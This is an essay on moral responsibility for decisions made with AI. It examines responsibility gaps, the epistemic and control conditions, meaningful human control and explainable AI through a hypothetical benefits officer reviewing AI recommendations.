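# Understandable algorithms and meaningful human control as conditions of moral responsibility for the use of AI

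## Moral responsibility and the doubt that AI raises about it

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and her conduct that makes it fitting to praise or blame her for it. Philosophers usually give it two conditions. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or could and should have known, what she was doing and what might follow. The control condition requires that the act or its outcome was suitably up to her. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that once required human intelligence, makes both conditions harder to meet. Many AI systems get their rules from data instead of from a programmer, and often nobody, including the makers, can explain why a system gave a particular output. Many philosophers and institutions have concluded that people stay responsible for what they do with AI only if they understand the algorithms (the procedures that lead from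 data to output) and keep enough control over the results.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer at a public agency has an eight-hour day to review 160 recommendations from an AI system, each to stop someone's payments. That gives her three minutes for each, with no breaks. She may override any of them, but she accepts a mistaken one, and a claimant who was entitled to the money loses her income. Responsibility for that loss could lie with the officer, who approved the recommendation, or with her managers, who set her workload. It could also lie with the agency, which is the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use), or with whoever built the system, probably another firm. Or there may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where the loss seems to call for a responsible person but nobody meets the conditions.

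### What "responsible" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has more than one sense. Someone is causally responsible for something if they brought it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. Causing it does not by itself make her blameworthy. The officer, the managers and whoever chose the data are all causally responsible for the claimant's loss in this limited sense.

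To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame or resentment for a wrong, and this depends a good deal on the attitude behind the act. The philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out in 1962 that people resent an injury done out of contempt in a way they would not resent the same injury done by accident. The claimant could reasonably feel differently about an officer who did not care than about one who was deceived by a forged document.

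Answerability, a lighter form of responsibility, means being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify one's conduct. The officer can owe the claimant an explanation without having done anything wrong. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, emphasizes the person affected by the decision. On his view, the officer needs to understand the decision partly so that she knows what she is doing and partly because the claimant may demand reasons from her.

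Legal liability determines who has to pay or face punishment under the law. It can differ from blame, since under strict liability a firm pays for damage without having been at fault. Where liability does depend on fault, the two conditions can be more or less strict. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes models based on culpability, which require a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts, from models based on negligence, which require that the person caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. The officer might escape liability under the culpability model and still be negligent.

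People also have responsibilities because of the roles they hold, even before anything goes wrong. Even when every recommendation is correct, the officer has a duty to see that people who qualify for support keep getting it.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci used such distinctions to argue that the responsibility gap is really four gaps with different causes.

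A culpability gap arises when people have acted wrongly but all of them have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented. In the benefits case, there would be such a gap if the officer could not have spotted the error, the developers could not have foreseen it and the managers had sound reasons to trust the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to take care, that victims may go without compensation, and that the public may turn its anger on a scapegoat. The officer would be an obvious scapegoat because their name is on the decision.

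A moral accountability gap is a loss of the ordinary ability to explain oneself to others. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, and the officer may be in the same position with the claimant on the telephone.

Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain and justify their actions to a forum that can question and judge them. Automation can weaken it even when the software is simple. When an agency automates, much of the discretion case workers had passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not disclose why the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits had failed.

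An active responsibility gap exists when people who design or use AI do not see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or see it but lack the training or motivation to act on it. The officer might believe that she can leave the checking to the software, or she might notice the errors and keep quiet because her manager wants targets met.

AI can create one of these gaps without creating another. Suppose the officer reads the file, sees that the claimant qualifies and stops the payments anyway to keep up her pace. She is plainly to blame, so there is no culpability gap, yet the agency may still be unable to explain why the system picked out this claimant. Suppose instead that the system applies a published rule that anyone can understand, but a wage record contains an error that nobody had reason to suspect. The agency can then fully explain the decision, but no one is to blame. Santoni de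 Sio and Mecacci argue from illustrative cases, such as the car and the doctor, which are enough to show that the gaps are distinct but not how common each one is.

### Aristotle's two excuses

The two conditions for blame go back to Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle observes that people praise and blame voluntary actions and pardon involuntary ones, and he argues that compulsion and ignorance make an action involuntary. An act is compelled when its cause lies outside the person and she contributes nothing, as when a bus brakes and a standing passenger treads on a stranger's foot. A host acts from ignorance when he serves nuts to a guest whose allergy he had no way of knowing about. A voluntary action, then, is one that starts in the agent while she is aware of the particular circumstances.

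Nobody physically forces the officer to act. Her position is closer to that of the man in another of Aristotle's examples, who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. No one would choose to do that in the abstract, but Aristotle considers it more voluntary than involuntary because the man chooses it at the time. He pardons wrongdoing under pressure only when no human being could withstand the pressure, and a quota of 160 cases is not that severe. The officer therefore cannot plead compulsion. But later philosophers require more for responsibility than the absence of compulsion, and it is harder to say how much control she needs over the outcome.

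Ignorance looks like the better excuse. Aristotle accepts it only when it concerns the particular facts of a case. The officer might be excused for not knowing that this claimant qualified, but not for being unaware that it is wrong to cut off people who qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things that a person arguably has to be aware of to be blameworthy: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the fact that she has an alternative. The officer knows that she is stopping someone's income, that this matters, and that she can override the recommendation, but she does not know that it is one of the bad ones.

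Whether that excuses her depends partly on what she must have believed about the consequences, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that she is responsible only if she believed that an event of exactly the kind that occurred could result. Others require only that she believed someone might be harmed. An officer who believes that the system never errs meets neither condition. One who knows that it sometimes errs meets the weaker condition with every approval, and quite possibly the stricter one too, because a wrongful loss of income is just what she would expect an error to cause.

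She might still be at fault for believing it. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance, which a person could and should have avoided, does not excuse, or not completely. Aristotle mentions double penalties for offences committed when drunk, because the offender could have avoided getting drunk, and punishment for people who are ignorant of the law through carelessness. In an example from the modern literature, John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. His mistake would normally excuse him, but it might not if he had thrown away the equipment's instructions unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an earlier failing of this sort a "benighting act". If the agency ran a training session on the system's known errors and the officer skipped it, the failing was hers. If the agency ran no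 session and gave her three minutes per case, the failing probably lies with whoever planned the work.

Michael Zimmerman and some other philosophers set a stricter condition for blame than common sense does. They argue that John is to blame for throwing the instructions away only if he was aware at the time that he was doing wrong, or if his unawareness resulted from an earlier fault that meets the same condition. By this standard, few careless people would be to blame. Opponents reply that it is enough that he could have known, and the phrase "could and should have known" in the epistemic condition reflects their view.

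### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn can leave everyone concerned with an excuse. He begins with ordinary machines. The maker supplies a manual that lays down what the device will do, and whoever runs it can then predict it, controls it, and takes on responsibility for what happens in normal use. If the device departs from the manual, responsibility goes back to the maker. A man who burns his house down with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

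1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which takes knowledge of the relevant facts and a free choice among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is running, in response to surroundings that its maker never saw. The maker therefore cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. The user cannot predict it either, since no fixed manual covers behaviour that is still changing. Often she cannot supervise it, because it is too fast for her or has information that she lacks.
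4. So neither of them had enough control over the harmful outcome, and it would be unjust to blame them for it.
5. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

In one of Matthias's cases, an office lift that learns its building's traffic patterns one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, which leads to a large financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run. Matthias answers that a statistical fact does not rule out errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible for one.

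Much of Matthias's paper traces how programmers lost control over what they make. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large set of numerical weights, and on his account the only way to find out what it has learned is to run test cases and observe the results. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error while in use, so its designer has to allow errors.

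The move from step 2 to step 4 is less secure than it looks, because a maker who cannot predict a particular output may still know what sort of mistakes to expect. Matthias himself discusses a lung-cancer detector whose designers accepted false alarms in order to miss fewer tumours, so they foresaw the false alarms. He excuses them because they picked the less dangerous error and the machine's limits were known beforehand. Those are reasons to think they behaved well, but they have little to do with a lack of foresight. He also grants in a footnote that a lift manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers properly might be responsible for selling the lift. Much of the gap therefore depends on how specific foresight has to be, and some philosophers deny that any gap that remains is a problem.

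Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that neither its programmers, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine, which cannot suffer punishment, could fairly be held responsible. Since he holds that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Philosophers have since looked for other kinds of gaps, and FAU's *Beyond Responsibility*, a workshop in Erlangen in April 2026, listed achievement and authorship among them.

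Matthias's argument only partly fits the benefits officer. Her system may well have stopped learning before the agency bought it, and no payment stops until she approves. But his point about information still applies. If the system draws on records she cannot see, or combines them in ways she cannot follow, she can override it but has no good way of telling when she should. Judges in several US states have been in that position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a 2016 investigation of the risk scores they used in sentencing showed that they did not fully understand how the probabilities were calculated, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Proposals for meaningful human control, which is control of a quality that supports moral responsibility, include conditions known as tracking and tracing that are meant to specify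 what the officer is missing.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Matthias treats control as a necessary condition of responsibility. If he is right, an officer who had no means of telling good recommendations from bad ones is not to blame for the claimant's loss, whatever buttons she could press (unless, as with John, she is to blame for lacking the means). A colleague who has an hour for each case, knows where the system tends to go wrong and can reverse any decision has the necessary control. It is still an open question whether she is responsible, because there might be a further requirement that she does not meet.

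We can infer her responsibility from her understanding and control only with the stronger claim that the two conditions are together sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually accept that the conditions are both necessary and jointly sufficient, and take anyone who meets them to be open to praise or blame for what she did. Blame also requires that she did something wrong. If the colleague weighed the evidence properly and the claimant still lost her income, the colleague is responsible for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Matthias's argument requires only that the conditions be necessary, but an agency that trains its officers, gives them an override and then declares them responsible for whatever they approve is assuming that the conditions are sufficient.

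## The argument that understanding and control preserve responsibility

The case for making understanding and control conditions of responsibility has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she meets the epistemic condition and the control condition.
2. When AI shapes the outcome, nobody meets the epistemic condition unless people understand the system's workings well enough, and nobody meets the control condition unless people keep sufficient control.
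3. An AI system cannot itself bear the responsibility.
4. So if people lack either the understanding or the control, no one is responsible.

The conclusion follows from the premises if an organisation can be responsible only through its people. Matthias reached a similar conclusion about learning machines. Others use the argument to demand that people keep both understanding and control. The World Council of Churches' *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026) asks that humans be able to interrupt AI weapons systems at any stage and that operators fully understand what the systems can do and what might result. It also says that humans must remain accountable, because a machine can neither suffer punishment nor reflect on its wrongdoing.

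### How much understanding premise 2 needs

Most philosophers accept premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition. This doesn't weaken the argument, since failing to understand a system would then be one way of lacking control over it. Others deny that there is a distinct epistemic condition. If they are right, opacity matters only where it weakens someone's control.

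Premise 2 is easier to attack, because a person can know what she is doing without knowing how her tools work. She may not even need knowledge to be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a case by the philosopher Gideon Rosen in which Dorfman puts what he believes is arsenic in his wife's tea. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so he has no good grounds for his belief. But the powder is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman does not strictly know that he is poisoning her, but he seems just as blameworthy as if he did.

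The benefits officer could be in a similar position. Suppose she has heard a rumour that the system makes mistakes with seasonal workers. She believes it, sees that the claimant is a seasonal worker, and approves the recommendation anyway. If the rumour is true, she has a true belief that she may be doing harm, although she understands nothing about the model. Premise 2 therefore holds only if very little understanding can count as "well enough" in some cases. Understanding matters most for an officer who has no other way of suspecting an error.

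She may also fail to recall what she knows when she needs it. Suppose she learned about the problem with seasonal workers at a training session but does not think of it when she reaches the claimant's file. Zimmerman and others hold that a belief counts toward responsibility only if the person is conscious of it when she acts, so she has an excuse unless she is to blame for the lapse. Opponents reply that a stored belief is enough, since otherwise people could escape blame by taking care not to think. If Zimmerman is right, training alone is not enough to make her responsible, because she also needs time to recall what she learned.

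### From "only if" to "if"

People often also conclude that responsibility is preserved once understanding and control are in place. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) comes close to this conclusion for control alone. It cites a theory on which moral responsibility *requires* rational control over the decision, then says that meaningful human control *ensures* that "moral responsibility and clear human accountability remain in place", even when no operator is constantly in charge.

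The numbered argument does not support that conclusion, because premise 1 is an "only if" statement and the conclusion requires an "if" statement. For example, the claimant receives payments only if she has filed a claim, but filing one does not entitle her to them.

One could try to repair the argument by putting "if and only if" into premise 1, since most philosophers think that the epistemic and control conditions are jointly sufficient. This is not enough, because the "unless" in premise 2 also expresses a necessary condition. The argument would need another premise, that whenever people understand the system and keep control of it, some person meets both conditions for the outcome in question. That is doubtful even if one sets aside counterexamples to the sufficiency of the conditions themselves. For example, an officer who understands the model perfectly could still stop the wrong person's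 payments without knowing it, because of a forged letter in the file.

### Who has to understand and control

The extra premise is also weak because the understanding and the control may belong to different people. An engineer at the firm that built the benefits system may understand it well but never see a claimant's file. The officer who sees the file can override the recommendation but does not understand the system. "People understand the system and people control it" is then true, but neither person meets both conditions, and premise 1 requires one person to meet both.

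The engineer and the officer are only two of the candidates for responsibility. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues list eight: the AI system, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithms. Nearly all have some excuse. For instance, the users have to work with a system they do not understand, and the managers neither understand it nor make the individual decisions.

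Premise 2 does not specify which of these people must understand and control the system, and those who call for both can be vague about it. The World Council of Churches address says that the soldiers who operate a weapon must understand it, but it includes manufacturers and programmers among the people who should be held accountable. *Meaningful human control* (2021) offers a partial answer. One of the four properties it says AI systems should have is that a person's responsibility is commensurate with her ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the officer's share of responsibility is smaller than her signature suggests, because her managers gave her three minutes per case.

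### Whether a machine could be responsible

Religious leaders as well as philosophers support Premise 3. Pope Leo XIV argues in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) that people cannot transfer moral responsibility to machines. The encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

The claim that responsibility cannot be handed to a machine can mean that a person who tries to do so remains responsible, or only that the machine does not become responsible, which leaves open whether anybody is. Premise 3 is only the second claim. Together with the other premises, it implies that responsibility can disappear altogether, so anyone who claims that it stays with humans has to show that some human meets the conditions for it.

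Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends premise 3 for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He argues that only an agent that can commit itself to a course of action can be responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. According to Keshet, a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. He thinks the same is true of a language model's output. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one, often partly at random. This randomness makes its answers vary, but in Keshet's view the model does not choose between them for a reason.

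Keshet relies on an incomplete account of training, in which models learn to predict human text and sampling plays no role. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on outputs that the models themselves have sampled, though this does not show that a model owns its actions. Functionalists, who hold that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, have a more basic objection, which is that a human brain can also be described as cells passing signals, without mentioning reasons or commitments. Keshet addresses functionalism and rejects it, but the dispute is old and not close to being resolved.

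Those who take the opposite view do not always claim that today's systems are moral agents. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes two positions in the literature. The first is that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough to support rationality and normative judgement. The second is that current systems are not moral agents because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. These positions are compatible, since the first concerns what is possible and the second what exists now. The argument about the benefits officer depends only on the second position.

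The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further and counts some existing software as moral agents. As Fritz and colleagues report, he thinks that traditional ethics overburdens humans by treating them as the only moral agents, and that it gives too much weight to intentions, which are little help when no designer or user could foresee what a learning system would do. Floridi therefore proposes to describe systems more abstractly, ignoring whether they have minds. A system is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, operates on its own and adapts, and it is a moral agent if its actions have morally good or bad effects. By this definition, a program that sorts job applications and discriminates against women is a moral agent, and the benefits system probably would be too.

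Fritz and colleagues object that nobody calls an avalanche or a rabid dog "moral" just because it hurts people. The avalanche is a poor example because it does not adapt, but the dog seems to pass all of Floridi's tests. Fritz and colleagues also argue that an agency can correct or switch off a faulty program without calling it a moral agent, and that calling it one may excuse the people behind it too early. Even if Floridi is right to call such programs moral agents, that does not refute premise 3. He calls them "accountable", meaning that people may modify, disconnect or delete them, but not morally responsible, because he thinks responsibility requires intention.

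Fritz and colleagues examine two other models. Deborah Johnson attributes agency to the combination of user, designer and machine, but responsibility only to beings with intentions. When something goes wrong, she thinks investigators should search among the designers and users until they find a responsible person or group. This assumes that one exists, which contradicts the numbered argument. Peter-Paul Verbeek's model is harder to reconcile with the argument's premises, which cover people and machines separately. He holds that moral agency emerges from the interaction between them and belongs to neither alone. On his view, the system shapes how the officer sees the claimant before she decides anything. Fritz and colleagues accept that technology influences people in this way, but object that if agency comes only from the interaction, we cannot hold any individual responsible. They would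 reserve the term "moral agent" for humans.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, give a different reason for excluding machines. They argue that moral duties bind people who could in principle change places. A bank employee who assesses loans might one day apply for one, and would then want the same fair treatment, whereas a machine could never be the applicant. They accept that a machine can be what the philosopher James Moor calls an implicit ethical agent, which functions in a moral setting much as a human would, but this weaker status does not make it a party to moral duties.

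### Authorship

Another part of the argument is less about blame than about whether the officer is the author of a decision or merely signed it. On this view, someone who cannot give reasons for a decision, or who could not have decided otherwise, is no longer its author.

Brand and Nannini hold that to act as an agent is to know and adopt the reasons for one's action. In their example, a bank employee grants a loan because her principle is to lend to people who can repay, and the applicant earns enough to do so. If she instead endorses an opaque system's recommendation, the only reason she can give is that the AI recommended the loan. They conclude that she has become an instrument of the system.

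This seems too strong. A good track record is a reason to follow a recommendation, and people rely on doctors and scientific studies whose reasoning they cannot check. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) accepts that such reliance is unavoidable and locates the problem in the system's values. He imagines a recruiter, Susan, who cares about diversity, team spirit and specialist skills, and who uses a system that ranks applicants without fully showing how it weighs these qualities. If the system's values significantly influence her choice and she has not endorsed them, the choice is less hers, even if the system makes no factual error. She also has to know what the system's values are, even if they happen to match her own.

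The benefits system must contain a judgement of this kind, because someone had to decide how many people may wrongly lose their income for each improper payment the agency prevents. An officer who would find that trade-off unacceptable, but has never heard of it, carries out someone else's policy 160 times a day. The agency could tell her what the trade-off is or let her adjust it. It could also have the system supply only the probability that a claimant does not qualify, and leave the decision to her. Zeiser warns that this last solution is incomplete, because choosing the data and what to measure also involves values. He thinks authorship probably comes in degrees, and that someone can be to blame for a decision without being its author. The officer may be to blame for approving carelessly, even though the decision reflects the values of whoever set the threshold.

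Joshua Brand of Télécom Paris, who co-wrote the bank example, argues that explainable AI, which is meant to show why a system produced an output, lets people justify what they do in morally important situations. Being able to justify an action helps to make them responsible for it, and their responsibility "conveys meaningful human control". On this account, explanation is necessary for control. The officer could use an explanation to decide when to override. But Brand derives control from responsibility, while the numbered argument makes responsibility depend on control. Someone who accepts both claims needs an independent test of one of them, or each will be the evidence for the other.

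The claim that people are responsible for a decision only if they could have decided otherwise also needs qualification. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses a Frankfurt case, a type of example named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have manipulated him into shooting Smith. Jones could not have prevented the death, but he is plainly responsible for it. Suppose, similarly, that the officer sees that the claimant qualifies but approves the software's rejection to save time, unaware that the software would have cancelled any override. The decision still seems to be hers. It would be different if she knew that overrides had no effect and had stopped reading the files for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolina Sartorio similarly argues that someone who knows she has no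 alternative can still be to blame, as long as the knowledge does not interfere with her deliberation.

### A formal definition

Beckers wanted a definition of responsibility precise enough to build into software. On his account, someone who performs an action is responsible for an outcome if she had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and she believed she could have avoided being responsible for it by doing something else. Causation is a separate condition, alongside the usual two. Roughly, an action causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of facts that together guarantee the outcome, and some alternative action would not have led to the outcome along the same causal path.

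As it stands, the belief condition is circular, since it mentions responsibility. Beckers replaces it with a comparison of probabilities, as the person herself estimates them. For an action *a* and an outcome *o*, there must be some alternative *b* for which one of these holds:

- Pr(*o* if she does *a*) > Pr(*o* if she does *b*)
- the two probabilities are equal, but Pr(*a* causes *o*) > Pr(*b* causes *o*)

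Let *o* be the wrongful loss of the claimant's income. The officer's approval caused it, because the recommendation and the approval together guaranteed that the payments would stop, but the recommendation alone did not. Suppose she thought there was a 2% chance that the recommendation was mistaken. By her own estimate, the probability of a wrongful loss was 0.02 if she approved and zero if she overrode, so she meets the first test. She would meet it even if she had put the chance of error at one in a million, and would fail it only if she had been certain that the recommendation was right.

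Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which makes this result less harsh. The degree is the difference between the two probabilities of the outcome, plus a weighted difference between the two probabilities of causing it. For the officer, both differences are 0.02. If she had been 90% sure that the recommendation was wrong, both would be 0.9, and her degree of responsibility would be 45 times as high. She cannot avoid responsibility by overriding every recommendation, since she would then be responsible for payments to people who do not qualify. Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame, so being responsible in his sense does not mean she acted badly.

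The second test deals with the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Beckers considers a firing squad in which each member is sure that the others will shoot. None of them raises the probability of the death, so by the first test alone no one would be responsible, which he finds unacceptable. An officer who believes that a colleague would have approved the recommendation in her place is likewise responsible, because her approval would cause the loss and her refusal would not.

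The separate causal condition matters when two people act alike. Suppose a second officer approves the same recommendation an hour later, when the payments have already stopped. She understood as much as the first officer and had as much control over her own approval, but she did not cause the loss, so she is not responsible for it, however careless she was. Beckers's control condition covers only the action. If it also covered outcomes, someone could argue that it already included causation, since the second officer had no control over the loss.

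His definition fits badly with premises 2 and 3. Under it, the officer needs only an estimate of how likely an error is, which she could get from a published error rate without understanding how the system works. Beckers also designed the definition for AI systems, which he takes to have control over whatever results from the correct operation of their programs. A benefits system that estimated its own chance of error could therefore be responsible, in his weak sense, for the claimant's loss. That assumption about control may be harmless for a program, but applying it to the officer takes for granted the main point in dispute, that she really controls an approval she has three minutes to consider.

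## What must be understood, and by whom

People who call for understandable algorithms usually want more than the error rate that would satisfy Beckers's definition, but they do not always say what people should understand. It could be how the model turns data into an output, how often it is wrong and about which people, or why it produced a particular output, such as a recommendation to stop one claimant's payments.

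Each kind of understanding can exist without the others. An engineer who knows the model's whole design may not know how often it is wrong about seasonal workers. An auditor who has compared a thousand recommendations with the correct decisions knows how often it makes such errors, but not why it picked out any one person. An officer who learns that a recommendation is based on a wage payment recorded in March knows the main reason for it, even if she knows nothing about the mathematics.

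Understanding the mechanism is most useful to the developer, who has to repair faults. The officer could do little with it in three minutes, and the claimant could do even less. Knowing how reliable the system is matters most to the agency, which has to decide whether to buy it and how much checking it needs. This also helps the officer judge how suspicious to be of its recommendations. But if 2% of them are wrong, she can infer only that her 160 cases probably include about three mistakes. To find them, she needs the reasons for particular outputs or some other evidence about the people concerned. The claimant also needs reasons, because they show her what to dispute.

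The terms transparency, interpretability and explainability overlap in this debate. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency as a state of affairs in which relevant, understandable information about something is available and accessible to a particular audience and sufficient for that audience's purpose. By this definition, an agency that published its model's entire code would not have made the model transparent to the claimant. The paper treats interpretability as the comprehensibility of information, and explanation as the act of communicating it. A system is therefore explainable if someone can give the people concerned an explanation they can use.

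Explaining a decision is different from justifying it, because an explanation can be accurate without giving a good reason for the decision. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of choosing a chess move because it makes the board look more balanced. That explanation does not justify the move, even if it happens to be the best one available. Similarly, if the system recommends stopping someone's payments because of her postcode, and she happens not to qualify, the recommendation is correct but her postcode does not justify it.

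Hayes and colleagues identify three sources of opacity, or lack of understandability: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts can fail to understand. The agency could require disclosure in its contract with the vendor and train its officers, but neither would make a complex model simple. Hayes and colleagues also cite the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defines opacity relative to a person and a time. For the officer, the relevant time is the three minutes before she approves. If an analysis reaches her a month later, the system is still opaque to her when she needs to understand it.

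### The case for giving the officer reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who make decisions with the help of AI often need to know the reasons behind its recommendations to be responsible, in the sense of blameworthy, for their decisions. Their main example is Herbert, a human resources manager whose company uses an AI system to assess job applicants. The system recommends against April, a Black woman, because of a hidden bias, and Herbert rejects her.

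Baum and colleagues first explain why it matters that someone is to blame. Like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, they think that the prospect of blame gives people an incentive to take care. They also appeal to justice for April, whom they compare with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to resent. People built and used the system that harmed April, so it seems wrong that she too should have nobody to resent. They admit that this is debatable, since it might be enough for April if someone answered for the decision without being to blame. The incentive is also limited, because it protects April only if Herbert would have found the bias by taking more care.

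Baum and colleagues then argue that when a system decides by itself, its developers and buyers often cannot take the blame. They are responsible at most indirectly, through some earlier fault, and because there are many of them, it is hard to single anyone out. Like Matthias's manufacturers, they may have had no way to foresee the output, partly because developers often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation and so cannot easily test for bias. And if they built and bought the least biased system possible, they did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues conclude that important decisions often need a "human in the loop", someone who sees each recommendation and makes the final decision. They allow exceptions, such as self-driving cars that are much safer than human drivers and leave no time to hand over control.

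How often this holds depends on how good those people's excuses are. In the benefits case the excuses are poor, because the managers could realise that three minutes is too short to find errors without foreseeing the error in this claimant's file. If the managers did have a good excuse, it would be perverse to put an officer in the loop just to have someone to blame. Her presence is worth something only if she can prevent mistakes, so the argument depends on what she can know.

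Baum and colleagues point out that people can know what they are doing under one description but not another. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, and since the system is accredited, his ignorance is not his fault. He therefore meets the epistemic condition of responsibility for rejecting her, but not for discriminating against her. If he learned from an explanation that the system had relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college is historically Black and suspect discrimination. But he would also need enough background knowledge to see what these details suggest, so Baum and colleagues claim only that explanations make the condition easier to meet.

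The example suits their argument unusually well because the wrong lies in the reason for the decision. Herbert cannot find out whether race influenced the recommendation without finding out what it was based on. Stopping the claimant's payments, by contrast, is wrong because she qualifies for them. The officer could discover that, and so learn what she is doing, from the file or by phoning the claimant, without any explanation of the output. An explanation would still be valuable because it would show the officer where to look when she has so little time.

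### When the officer and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues give a further argument that does not depend on hidden bias. Suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale and her knowledge of a foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may have a bug, or it may have detected a pattern he missed, for instance that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Because Herbert cannot tell which, Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he does. He cannot deliberately pursue his goal of hiring the best person, or even of harming the company by hiring a bad one.

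They argue that this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a human in the loop without explanations. When Herbert and the system agree, its recommendation is pointless because he would have made the same decision without it. When they disagree and his own reasons are inconclusive, he lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires.

Both sides of the dilemma are overstated. Agreement can be good evidence. Suppose that an officer and a system each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong, and that their errors are independent. They will both be right in 81% of cases and both be wrong in 1%, so when they agree they are right about 99% of the time. (An officer who glances at the file after reading the recommendation is not an independent judge, and her agreement adds much less.)

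Disagreement need not make the decision arbitrary either. Baum and colleagues concede in a note that Herbert could follow whichever of the two has the better track record, but reply that the records may be equally good, or hard to establish, since a company may never find out whether it hired the best applicant. The agency has a similar problem if it learns about most of its mistakes from appeals. But the officer could keep the payments going while she looks into the case. If her managers allow this and she approves the recommendation anyway, she knowingly takes a risk with someone's income. On the view that blame requires only a belief that someone might be harmed, she can be to blame even if nobody has explained the recommendation to her.

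### Reasons and counterfactuals

Baum and colleagues also argue that the most helpful explanation would identify the system's motivating reasons. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, whether or not they are true. A person who eats spinach because she wrongly believes that it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason that is not a normative one. For software, Baum and colleagues use "motivating reasons" to mean the pieces of information that played a certain role in producing the output, which does not imply that the system is aware of them. If the officer knows what they are, she can check whether they are true and whether they support the recommendation.

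She also needs to know what role each piece of information played. In one version of the hiring case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Suppose Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a different input would have changed the output. He cannot tell from it whether the system counted the bribe as evidence of bad character or merely disregarded the Yale degree because of it, and he might agree with only one of these ways of treating the bribe.

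The officer could face the same problem with a deposit in the claimant's bank account. If she knows only that without the deposit the system would not have recommended stopping the payments, she cannot tell whether the system counted it as wages or as a sign of hidden savings, and she would check these in different ways. Current techniques may or may not be able to produce accurate explanations of this kind, and Baum and colleagues leave much of the practical work to future research.

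### What the claimant is owed

Coeckelbergh's second ground for explanation is that the claimant may demand reasons, and it would hold even if the officer could decide well without an explanation. He thinks technical explainability is only a means to answering the people affected. The officer gives the reasons, so the software does not have to explain itself, but it has to be transparent enough for her to explain the decision. She has to select what the claimant wants and needs to know, not list everything that contributed to the decision, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking people in the claimant's position what that is. Others may demand reasons on behalf of someone who cannot. Where decisions are made too fast for anyone to answer for them, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation.

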